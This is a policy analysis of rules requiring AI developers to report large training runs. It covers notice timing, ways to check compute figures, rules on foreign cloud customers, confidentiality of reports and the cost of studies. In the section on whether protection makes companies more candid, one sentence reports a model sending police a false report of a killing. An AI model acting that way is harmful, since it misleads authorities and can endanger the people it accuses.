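The quarterly report works well here only because of lucky timing. If the run had started three days later, on 4 March, it would have reached about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of the quarter. The developer would have had nothing to report in April, and officials would have learned of the run on 15 July, six weeks after training ended. The 2024 proposal reduced this risk because it also required developers to report on the next six months. Under that rule, a developer that had already decided on the run would have reported it on 15 January, 45 days before the actual start on 1 March.

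When notice is due only after a run crosses the threshold, the developer can report computing it has already done rather than a forecast. But the larger the cluster, the less warning the notice gives. A cluster five times as large would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 6 and finish the run on day 18. With 14 days to file, the developer could send its notice on day 20, two days after the run ended.

Only the notice filed before training starts gives dependable warning, but some of its forecasts will be wrong. A fixed 30-day wait could also hold up a developer that decides quickly and already has idle chips, which would be expensive at this scale. Lawmakers could avoid this delay by making the notice due within a week of the developer approving the budget or reserving the chips, and in any case before training starts. A company could then decide on Monday, file on Tuesday and start on Wednesday. Officials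 would have less warning before the start, but would still have the 90 days of training to prepare.

Annual reports come too late to help officials prepare for a particular model, but they suit a list of runs that ended just below the threshold. Officials need that list when they decide whether to move the threshold. The best combination is probably a short notice before each large run, a closing report within 30 days of its end and an annual list of smaller runs. A quarterly report would add little.

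### Runs that change or stop

Engineers may extend a run that is going well, move it to another cluster, or end it because the model has stopped improving. The developer should therefore have to correct its notice when plans change. A sensible trigger would be a change of more than 30 per cent in planned compute, the margin that the European Commission allows for estimates, or a shift of more than two weeks in the end date. If the developer in the example decided on day 60 to train for another 60 days, the total would rise to about 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the end date would move to 28 July. With a corrected notice, officials could give the testers other work for June.

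A run that starts below the threshold and grows past it is harder to handle. On the example cluster, a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 23 days. If the developer decides on day 23 to continue, the run will pass 10^26 about six days later, so the notice should be due at once. A developer could plan every run just under the threshold and extend it later to avoid giving early notice. Its contracts would help expose this, since a company that reserved a cluster for 90 days probably never intended a 23-day run.

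If the developer abandons the example run on day 20, it will have used about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials would never learn of the run under a rule that applies only once a run crosses the threshold. If they had received advance notice, they would need a closing entry that gives the compute used and the reason for stopping. Without one, they would keep testers waiting for a model that will not be finished. A developer that stopped because of a safety concern may prefer to write "technical problems", so officials should not rely much on the stated reasons.

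Each run also needs an identification number that stays the same if the developer later resumes training from the saved parameters. Otherwise the developer could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, restart under a new name and report neither part.

### Checking the figures

Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements all depend on compute figures that developers supply, with no independent technical way to check them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted the same weakness and the lack of random inspections in *Governing Through the Cloud*, and proposed using compute providers as a second source.

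A provider already keeps most of the records this check needs, because it bills customers for chips and hours. The example run takes 216 million chip-hours, and a developer that reported nothing would find it very hard to explain that entry in the provider's accounts. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, whose work Ansari summarises, have proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. A warning at a quarter of 10^26 FLOP, or about 17 million chip-hours, would reach officials on day 8 of the example run if the provider passed it on immediately.

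But the bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. Software can guess which from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

Software that classifies 95 per cent of jobs correctly can still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags as training runs. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the software is right about 95 per cent of each kind, it will flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it is not enough to justify a fine.

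Chip sales show who could train a large model. Exporters already have to report to the Commerce Department after shipping certain powerful computers to some countries, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 743.2 High performance computers*. Chaudhry proposed a registry to track large collections of computing hardware. Officials could use it to notice, for example, that a company had bought 100,000 chips but reported no cluster. The registry would have to track resales too. Sellers may also help track chips. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

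Electricity use is harder to hide. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the example cluster draws about 140 megawatts, or 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari. A long training run also keeps power use high and steady, whereas the power used to serve customers tends to rise and fall with the hours people are awake. But other scientific computing can produce the same steady pattern, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

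Satellite images can show a new data centre, its cooling equipment and its electrical substation, and infrared sensors can pick up its heat. Officials could compare the sites they see with those in the reports. This would be most useful abroad, where they can't demand an electricity bill. They would learn little about a company that rents part of a large building.

Some researchers want chips to count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could serve as a starting point, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software could access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for it to spread widely. On that estimate, secure counters could not be in wide use before late 2031, so a reporting duty in the next few years will have to work without them.

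Logs allow a more exact check afterwards. A developer should have to keep its records of chip use, restarts and budget approvals for several years, so that an inspector can recalculate a total or see whether ten "experiments" were really one run. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act needs records made at the time and independent verification, because otherwise oversight begins too late. A developer that writes up its logs only after a question arises can leave things out. Developers could avoid suspicion of this by sending officials a digital fingerprint of their logs each month. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered the logs.

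Outside auditors can trace a sample of chip-hours from the electricity bill to the finished model. They are the best check on mistakes of method, such as leaving out reinforcement learning, but the company usually pays them and decides what they see. Employees may know of deliberate evasion that meters would not detect, which is the argument for the confidential channel Chaudhry proposes for workers at AI companies.

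| Check | Under-reporting it could detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider's records | A rented run that the developer omitted or understated | A run split among providers, unless officials combine the records |
| Chip sales | A large cluster that nobody reported | What the cluster did |
| Electricity use | Heavy computing at a site whose owner reported none | Whether the chips were training or serving customers |
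| Satellite and infrared images | A data centre missing from the reports | Who used the chips inside it |
| Retained logs | Understated totals, omitted stages, runs labelled as experiments | Work for which the developer kept no logs |
| Outside auditors | Wrong methods and totals that don't match the accounts | Clusters that the company conceals from them |
| Confidential channel for workers | Deliberate splitting or relabelling | Honest mistakes that nobody noticed |

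Penalties give developers a reason to take these checks seriously. In the United States it is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. That crime does not cover an honest forecast that turns out wrong, so a reporting law also needs a civil penalty for failing to file or correct a notice, one that does not require proof of a lie. An executive should sign the closing report, as the FTC requires for answers to its study orders. A developer that promptly corrects its own mistake should pay little or nothing, because otherwise a company that discovers an omission has a reason to keep quiet about it.

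### Rules on foreign cloud customers

The American government has already tried to make compute providers report training runs, though only those of foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American companies that rent out computing verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department when they knew of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

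The executive order required a report to contain at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The order also covered foreign companies that resell American computing services. A reseller would report to its American supplier, which would pass the report to the government. If the reseller refused, the supplier would have to stop it from offering the service.

The proposal combined requirements from two presidents' orders. President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021 to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers under false names. The reports on training came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, so they lost their basis when Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department does not appear to have completed either part. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) lists no final rule.

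Commerce turned to foreign customers again in November 2026, this time through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

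The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a frontier model using 10^26 operations.

The interim rule does add reporting requirements, but they concern chips. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the shipper files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports: the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its computing performance, the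 quantity and the date. A data centre that relies on the rule's exception for systems that recommend products or posts must also file a notice.

Suppliers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre withholds this information, the law will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. None of these duties covers the size or dates of a training run, but the monthly reports could help check the cluster field of a model report if an American developer trains in, say, Malaysia. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give officials a second set of figures if Malaysia shared them.

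A court may still narrow the rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

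### Objections to reports from compute providers

Customers rent computing on the understanding that the provider will not inspect their work, and European companies in particular worry about American officials seeing their data. Heim and his co-authors answer that a provider can use billing information and basic hardware measurements to estimate the amount of computing, and often to tell training from other work, without reading the customer's code or data. The provider could not confirm what data a model learned from or which safety tests the developer ran, but a report on compute doesn't require either. The Bureau replied in 2024 that European privacy law either did not protect the information or allowed its collection under an exemption.

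This answer is good enough for runs above 10^26 FLOP, whose customers are large companies rather than private individuals. It does not remove the commercial worry, because chip-hours can reveal when a competitor's next model is coming. The provider already knows this, so the added risk comes from anyone else who sees the report. Heim's group uses banks as a precedent, since they have long kept records on their customers and reported suspicious payments. But a bank that fears punishment may report far too much. A fixed number of chip-hours would leave providers less to guess about than a test of suspicion.

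Self-supply is a more serious problem, because developers such as Google and Meta own their chips and would write both reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends applying the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, so that companies can't avoid them by calling the work internal. That closes the legal gap, but officials would still have to rely more on electricity use, chip purchases and auditors for these developers than for those that rent computing.

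Customers might also move to foreign clouds. When the Commerce Department first asked about identity checks in 2021, some of the 21 commenters warned that its proposed restrictions would send business abroad, and others doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology think tank ITIF, similarly argued that the plan's deficiencies would make it ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University, supported the identity checks but advised the department to delay the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Heim and his colleagues also consider international adoption essential.

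Waiting for allies makes sense before requiring reports on foreign customers, who can choose a provider in another country. The case for waiting is weak for American developers, because they would have to report their own runs wherever the chips were. If an American developer moved to a cloud in Norway, officials would lose only the provider's copy of the report. They could recover part of that information by requiring the developer, as a condition of using a foreign cloud, to get a signed record of its chip-hours from the provider and keep it with its logs.

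## Who may see the reports and what they may be used for

Several groups outside government would like to read a report on the example run of 2027. A competitor that learned in February that the run would end on 29 May could bring forward its own release, or bid early for the chips the run would free up. Investors could trade on news that a developer had doubled a run or abandoned one. This matters more now that developers are selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, according to Hoefer's article. A foreign intelligence service would care most about the cluster's location and the gaps in its security, which could help it steal the model's parameters or sabotage the site. People suing a developer would look for proof of what its staff knew, such as an admission that they had stopped a run over a safety problem.

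Some of this information soon stops being sensitive. Planned dates, for example, matter little once the model is on sale. But a data centre stays at the same address for many years, and a security weakness is worth hiding until somebody fixes it.

### Reports held by the FTC

If the FTC collected the reports with study orders, two sections of the FTC Act would protect them. Section 6(f) bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. Under section 21, as printed in the U.S. Code, whatever a company supplies for a study counts as confidential if the company marks it so. If the FTC decides that a marked document does not deserve protection, it must give the company at least ten days' notice before releasing it. The company can then go to court, and if it asks the judge to delay the release, the FTC must withhold the document until the judge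 rules on that request.

Section 21 still lets the FTC give the information to either house of Congress or to any committee or subcommittee, but the agency must immediately tell the company about the request. Once a committee has the information, the FTC no longer controls it, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate.

Federal and state law enforcement agencies can also receive study answers if an agency officer certifies that the agency will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Foreign agencies can receive them on similar but stricter terms, though their access expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, according to a note in the official text of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914). The FTC can also use relevant answers in its own cases, where the judge decides how much to keep under seal.

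This list does not include an office that tests AI models. Section 21 has an exception for other federal agencies, but they may use a company's individual answers only for economic, statistical or policymaking purposes. The exception also refers to a paperwork provision that Congress has since rewritten twice, so it is unclear how much of the exception still applies. The FTC therefore could not safely pass notice of an upcoming training run to government testers without the developer's consent, which is a serious drawback of using study orders for advance warning.

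When an investigation of possible law-breaking ends, the company investigated can ask for its documents back. Section 21 gives the recipient of a study order no such right, so the FTC could keep a developer's answers for decades.

### Requests from the public

Anyone, including a competitor, can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 21 exempts material that the FTC gathers while investigating possible violations, but not material it gathers for a study, so the agency would need other grounds to refuse a request for a study's records. ProPublica, a news organisation, has listed Section 6(f) among the laws that agencies cite when they refuse requests. Exemption 4 of the Act is more general and covers "trade secrets and commercial or financial information" that is privileged or confidential, according to the *Statutory Appendix* filed in the leading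 case.

That case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store earned from food stamps. Until the ruling, courts had generally let an agency withhold such information only if it showed that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

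Most frontier developers would pass this test easily for training compute, because they already refuse to publish it. IBM and Writer, which disclose theirs, could not claim that the same figures are secret. The ruling therefore gives more protection to companies that consistently keep their figures secret. A 2016 amendment may limit this protection a little. Even when the exemption applies, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Courts still disagree about how much harm this requires.

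Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. According to *Interco, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company cannot use the Freedom of Information Act itself to block a release, but can ask a court to review whether the agency's decision is arbitrary or unlawful.

The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, will often make the release unlawful. It forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets and many other kinds of business information unless the law authorises them to. Offenders face up to a year in prison and must be removed from their jobs. Courts have read the Act as covering nearly everything that Exemption 4 covers, so where the exemption allows an agency to withhold information, the Act comes close to requiring it.

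Neither law does much to keep the reports from other parts of government. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Lawyers generally understand the Trade Secrets Act to allow agencies to answer congressional committees and court orders, and to share information with each other where a statute or valid regulation permits it. Congress could also authorise publication in the law that creates a reporting duty. One sentence allowing the agency to publish the number of covered runs each year would avoid most of these disputes.

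### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports would have come under a shorter rule, Section 705(d), which forbids officials to disclose information that the President considers confidential or that the company has asked them to protect. The President can lift the ban by finding that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

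Under its *Confidential information* regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks it to. The President has delegated the power to release answers to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau, so one official could decide that the country's defence required publishing a developer's plans.

Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, the courts or other agencies, but other provisions do. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure*, a newer clause in the same chapter, expressly allows disclosure to congressional committees and in legal proceedings. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph to Section 705 that named itself and the Justice Department as permitted readers of a price-control office's records. It removed that paragraph in 1992. A developer could argue from these examples that Congress knows how to make an exception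 and made none for ordinary surveys. A committee would answer that Congress does not give up its access to government records by saying nothing.

Other agencies probably have the stronger practical claim to see the reports, because the Bureau carries out many surveys at the request of the armed forces and would have little reason to if it could not share the results with them. A new law should still name the office that prepares tests.

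### Reports in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and source code, along with public security and the conduct of legal proceedings. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against attack and must delete it once they no longer need it. None of the American rules described above contains a general duty to delete data.

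The Commission and national authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. They may also share confidential information with non-EU regulators covered by an adequate confidentiality agreement. Courts reviewing a Commission fine would need to see the evidence behind it. Article 78 gives the European Parliament no special access. Members of the public can apply for Commission documents under a separate regulation, but the Commission can withhold them to protect a company's commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours release.

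Under the Act's *Recital 167*, confidentiality is meant to ensure trust and constructive cooperation between authorities. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance that favours secrecy over scrutiny. The post attributes to Article 78 a phrase about not hindering enforcement that does not appear there. Its broader concern is still reasonable, because officials risk a lawsuit if they reveal too much but seldom face any consequence for revealing too little. However, Article 78 lists the effective implementation of the Act among the interests that officials must protect, and it borrows exceptions from EU trade-secrets law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

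### Data for statistics only

All these rules mainly limit who may read a report, but a stricter approach also limits what readers may do with it. The main American example is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. When an agency collects information under the law's pledge of confidentiality, it may use the answers only to describe groups, such as an industry. Without a company's consent, the agency may not use that company's answers to regulate, investigate or penalise it, or to make any other decision about it.

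Employees and approved researchers who handle the data must swear to protect it, and wilful disclosure can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Other agencies, congressional committees and litigants cannot obtain identifiable answers for their own purposes. Congress gave the Line of Business returns similar protection in 1980.

If a regulator adopted this model for training runs, the statistical office could not alert testers, warn a security agency that a cluster was poorly protected, or help another office prove that a developer had broken a reporting rule. If a developer reported a run ten times larger than any before it, the office could eventually publish a higher total, but only if that total included enough other companies to conceal the developer's figure.

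A law that keeps statistical reports confidential hinders enforcement less than it first appears to, because it protects the statistical office's copy and not the company's own files. The 1980 rule for the Line of Business data required the FTC to obtain whatever it needed for law enforcement through its ordinary procedures. Investigators who had some other reason to suspect a company could therefore demand the same logs from it directly, but they could not use the statistical reports to identify which companies to suspect.

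Dividing the questions between two offices would keep some of the benefit. A statistical agency could ask how developers split their computing between experiments and long runs, or how often runs fail, since nobody has to act on one company's answer. An operational office would receive the brief notice about each upcoming run, but it could not use the statistical answers to spot false notices.

### Does protection make companies more candid?

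Several recent works on AI incidents argue that companies report more openly if they don't expect officials to use the reports against them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body founded by leading developers, warns that shared information quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or harm to their competitive position. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, calls this a perverse incentive, because the companies best able to understand a failure are the most reluctant to document it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near-misses, to counter this incentive.

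*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives two precedents. It attributes under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, to fears about intellectual property. European aviation has done better. Its rules oblige pilots, engineers and others to report dangerous events, but also require authorities to remove identifying details and generally protect people who report honest mistakes. A duty to report can therefore coexist with lenient treatment of those who comply.

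The case against protecting reports is that the most candid report is often the best evidence of wrongdoing. Hoefer points out that a good incident report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove. In July 2026, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police, who heard in early October, criticised the delay. Under a broad use restriction, a company could report such a delay to one agency and then argue that no other agency may hold it responsible.

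Protecting reports from disclosure can also leave the public uninformed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that there is currently no adequate way to turn private analysis of incidents into public accountability. It recommends releasing part of the data or giving oversight bodies regular reports on trends. Voters and journalists need some such disclosure to judge whether officials respond to what they learn. Without it, they couldn't distinguish an office that ignored warnings for three years from one that received none.

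The evidence that protecting reports makes developers more candid is weaker than supporters' confidence suggests. It consists mostly of reasoning about incentives and comparisons with other industries, and nobody has compared how AI developers answer the same questions with and without protection. Aviation is also a favourable case, because airlines want to prevent crashes at least as much as regulators do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that such reporting systems work well for risks that regulators and industry both want to reduce. A developer hurrying to release a model before its competitors may not share officials' wish to know about the model early.

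Protection is also more valuable for answers that officials can't easily check, such as why a developer stopped a run or which safety problems its staff discussed, because a frightened company can write something true but useless. Officials do not need to rely heavily on goodwill for chip counts or dates, since a compute provider's records can expose a false figure.

A narrow use restriction would therefore be better than either extreme. Officials could use run notices to plan tests, set thresholds and enforce the reporting duty, but they could not use an explanation of a failed run as evidence in an unrelated case. The protection would cover only the report. The underlying logs and emails would stay open to normal demands, so a company could not make evidence unusable by reporting it. The protection would not cover false reports or deliberate misconduct. European aviation law makes a similar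 exception for wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The restriction should be in the statute. In its current surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding and that it wants their forecasts only for aggregate, statistical purposes. Such assurances help, but a later official could change them much more easily than Congress could amend a statute. The choice of agency also matters, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers it by comparing regulators with other government bodies. A developer would probably write more freely to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards, than to the FTC, which was investigating several developers in late 2026.

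### Why totals give companies away

Totals usually concealed each manufacturer's figures in the 1970s because hundreds of companies contributed, but they reveal much more when only a few do.

Suppose three developers report all their runs above 10^26 FLOP for the year. Company A used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, B used 3 × 10^26 and C used 1.2 × 10^26. Officials publish only the total, 10.2 × 10^26. B subtracts its own 3 and learns that A and C together used 7.2. B knows that C used at least 1, because C would not have had to report otherwise. A therefore used at most 6.2, which is only about 3 per cent above the true figure. If B can tell from public news about chips that A used more than C, it also knows that A used at least half of 7.2, or 3.6.

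A common test for whether a total is safe would miss this problem. A total passes if the remainder, after removing the two largest contributors, is at least a certain share of the largest contributor's figure, such as 10 per cent. Here the remainder is 1.2, or 20 per cent of A's figure, so the total passes. But the test assumes that B knows almost nothing about C's figure, when B can already infer all but 0.2 of it from the reporting threshold.

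Publishing totals repeatedly reveals even more. If officials publish a running total that rises from 10.2 × 10^26 to 13.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter when only one developer finished a large run, anyone can calculate that the run took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The release of a new model soon afterwards would probably show whose run it was.

Officials have three main ways to publish something useful without this problem. The table applies them to the example run, which ends in May 2027.

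| Remedy | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | A developer completed a run of between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | The range is too wide to show a year's growth |
| Delayed release | The exact compute, in mid-2028 | Outsiders can't use the figure to question current decisions |
| Tiered access | The public learns the number of runs; approved researchers see the exact compute | Few people can check the government's conclusions |

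Ranges are the simplest option, but they have to be wide to hide much. If compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a tenfold range covers about 17 months of growth. Narrower ranges would show the trend better but protect the companies less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends making each category broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. With three developers, that may leave only one category.

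Publishing after a delay works well for compute figures and dates, which soon lose their commercial value. If the largest training runs grew fivefold in a year, a year-old figure for the largest run would describe a run only a fifth the size of the current largest. Officials should not publish locations or security weaknesses on any fixed schedule, because delay does not reliably make them safe to release.

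Tiered access lets officials show each reader only the fields that reader needs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls a version of this "differential disclosure." The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a voluntary incident hub in which only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. That would protect developers from competitors but give independent researchers too little information. A congressional committee and a few sworn outside researchers should also see the exact compute figures, so they can check whether the public summaries are fair.

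Copies of a report, and documents that draw on it, need the same protection as the original. Under its rules for chemical-weapons inspections, the Bureau of Industry and Security marks documents as confidential if officials derive them from confidential business information. Without such a rule, details of a planned training run could leak from a briefing note even if the original report never left a secure system.

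The best approach would probably be to publish a yearly count of training runs in broad compute ranges, release exact compute figures after about two years, and give a few approved readers earlier access. Even the count could identify a company if only one developer trained anything in the highest range, so officials would sometimes have to merge ranges.

### When the government is hacked

Secrecy laws can deter an official from leaking a report, but they do little to stop a foreign hacker. US law requires listed companies to file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC alleged in court that hackers broke into its filing system in 2016 and stole earnings announcements before they were published. According to the SEC, traders used the stolen information to bet on share prices ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

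In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo through a weakness in Microsoft's cloud service. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The Bureau's proposal of September 2024 still asked developers to report their planned runs to the Commerce Department by ordinary email.

A stolen collection of training reports could do more damage than either breach, because it would cover all the largest developers at once. Under a standing duty, this risk grows with every report that officials keep. A study order creates a smaller collection, but the FTC may hold it long after publishing its findings.

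The simplest protection is not to collect the most dangerous details, such as a cluster's exact address. An inspector can read a full security assessment at the developer's office and record only the result. Officials should keep the remaining notices on a system separate from ordinary email, with a log of everyone who opens them.

Officials should also delete different fields at different times. They should keep the compute figure for years, because they need a long series of figures to decide where to set the threshold. They can delete the cluster's location and the planned dates once the run has ended and any inspection is complete. The EU's deletion rule supports this approach, but an official could easily claim to need everything indefinitely. A fixed deletion date for each field would be harder to evade.

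## What studies and reporting duties cost, and how long they take

Reports are of little use to officials if they arrive too late. The FTC's recent studies took from six months to almost four years to produce a published report. Companies also spend money preparing their answers, though much less than it costs to train a frontier model.

### How long FTC studies took

The last column of the table shows how much the largest AI training run would grow over the same length of time if training compute rose fivefold a year.

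| Study | Orders | First report | Months | Growth in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent assertion entities | Announced September 2013; clearance August 2014 | October 2016 | 37, including 11 for clearance | About 140 times |
| Internet providers' use of customer data | March 2019 | October 2021 | 31 | About 60 times |
| Social media and video streaming | December 2020 | September 2024 | 45 | About 400 times |
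| Pharmacy benefit managers, which negotiate drug prices for health plans | June 2022 | July 2024 (interim) | 25 | About 30 times |
| Surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices | July 2024 | January 2025 (initial findings) | 6 | About twice |
| AI partnerships | January 2024 | January 2025 | 12 | 5 times |
| Companion chatbots | September 2025 | None known by early December 2026 | 15 so far | About 7 times so far |

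Only the patent study needed clearance from the White House budget office. The FTC announced the study in September 2013 and published its draft questions a week later. It then extended the comment period, received 70 comments and rewrote many of the questions. It published the new version in May 2014, and the budget office approved it that August, as ATM Marketplace (2014) reported. Consultation and rewriting therefore took up most of the 11 months. The FTC had expected to finish the report in 2015 but published it in October 2016.

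A study can be slow even if it avoids clearance. The social media study had nine recipients, the most the FTC can question without clearance, and was still the slowest. The companies had to explain how they collected data, chose advertisements and used algorithms, and staff had to make their answers comparable. The report mainly described practices in 2019 and 2020, which were almost four years old when it came out.

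The FTC revised the internet provider study after it began, sending orders to three advertising affiliates in August 2019. The companies caused some of the delay in the pharmacy study. The FTC said in its 2024 interim report that several had still not supplied everything after two years, and it threatened to take them to court.

The two fastest reports came out on 17 January 2025, three days before a change of administration, which probably hurried both. The surveillance pricing report contained only initial findings, so the six months it took are not a fair measure of how long a complete study takes.

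Officials can use the answers months before the public sees a report. In the AI partnership study, FTC staff had the last answers about four months before publication. But the study took 12 months, and in that time developers introduced at least eight leading models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI's Grok-2.

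o1 mattered most for anyone studying compute, because it made reinforcement learning after pre-training much more important. A questionnaire on compute written in January 2024 could easily have treated that later training as a minor item.

### Official burden estimates

Federal agencies estimate the cost of a reporting duty by multiplying four numbers:

annual cost = respondents × reports a year × hours per report × hourly cost

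For a one-off study, the number of reports is one. If different kinds of companies receive different questions, the agency does the calculation for each group and adds the results.

The FTC's *Supporting Statement for a Paperwork Reduction Act Submission to OMB* estimated that answering the patent study would take companies 29,600 hours in total. The agency planned to question about 25 patent companies, at 845 hours each, and about 15 wireless chip makers and other patent owners, at 565 hours each. At $250 an hour, a rate that allowed for managers and outside lawyers, the work would cost $7.4 million.

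Companies disagreed sharply about the FTC's estimate that the first draft would take 90 to 400 hours per company. Qualcomm thought it would need 250,000 hours and more than $25 million. Microsoft expected to spend several million dollars, partly because the FTC wanted "all documents" about each of its 557 licence agreements, 60,323 documents in total. The FTC then narrowed this request to the agreements themselves and studies written for senior managers or outsiders, which it expected to cut Microsoft's total to under 3,000 documents. Many of the commenters who called the original estimate reasonable were businesses that patent companies had been suing, so they would have gained from the study without having to answer most of it.

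The next table compares that estimate with three for recurring reports.

| Collection | Respondents | Total hours | Average hours per respondent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent study | About 40 | 29,600, once | 740 | $7.4 million |
| Quarterly AI reports proposed in 2024 | 0 to 15 | 5,000 a year | 333 if there were 15 | $750,000 a year at $150 an hour |
| Quarterly Financial Report | About 12,250 | About 107,000 a year | 9 | About $10 million a year at $95 an hour |
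| Proposed annual survey of factories' energy use | 4,500 | 8,484 a year | 2 | $805,895 a year |

The Commerce Department's AI proposal gave the total hours but did not break them down by company or task, so reviewers could not tell whether the department expected many short reports or a few long ones. Each quarterly report would take about 83 hours if there were 15 respondents, or 250 hours if there were five.

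The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, proposed the factory survey as an annual addition to a longer survey that it runs every four years (EIA, 2026). The new form has about 60 questions instead of more than 250, according to PolicyRisk's *EIA Rolls Out Annual Factory Energy Use Survey* (2026). Factories can complete it in only two hours because they already have their energy bills. A developer that already logs its chip use could complete the compute section of a report almost as easily, but explaining its security or test results would take much longer.

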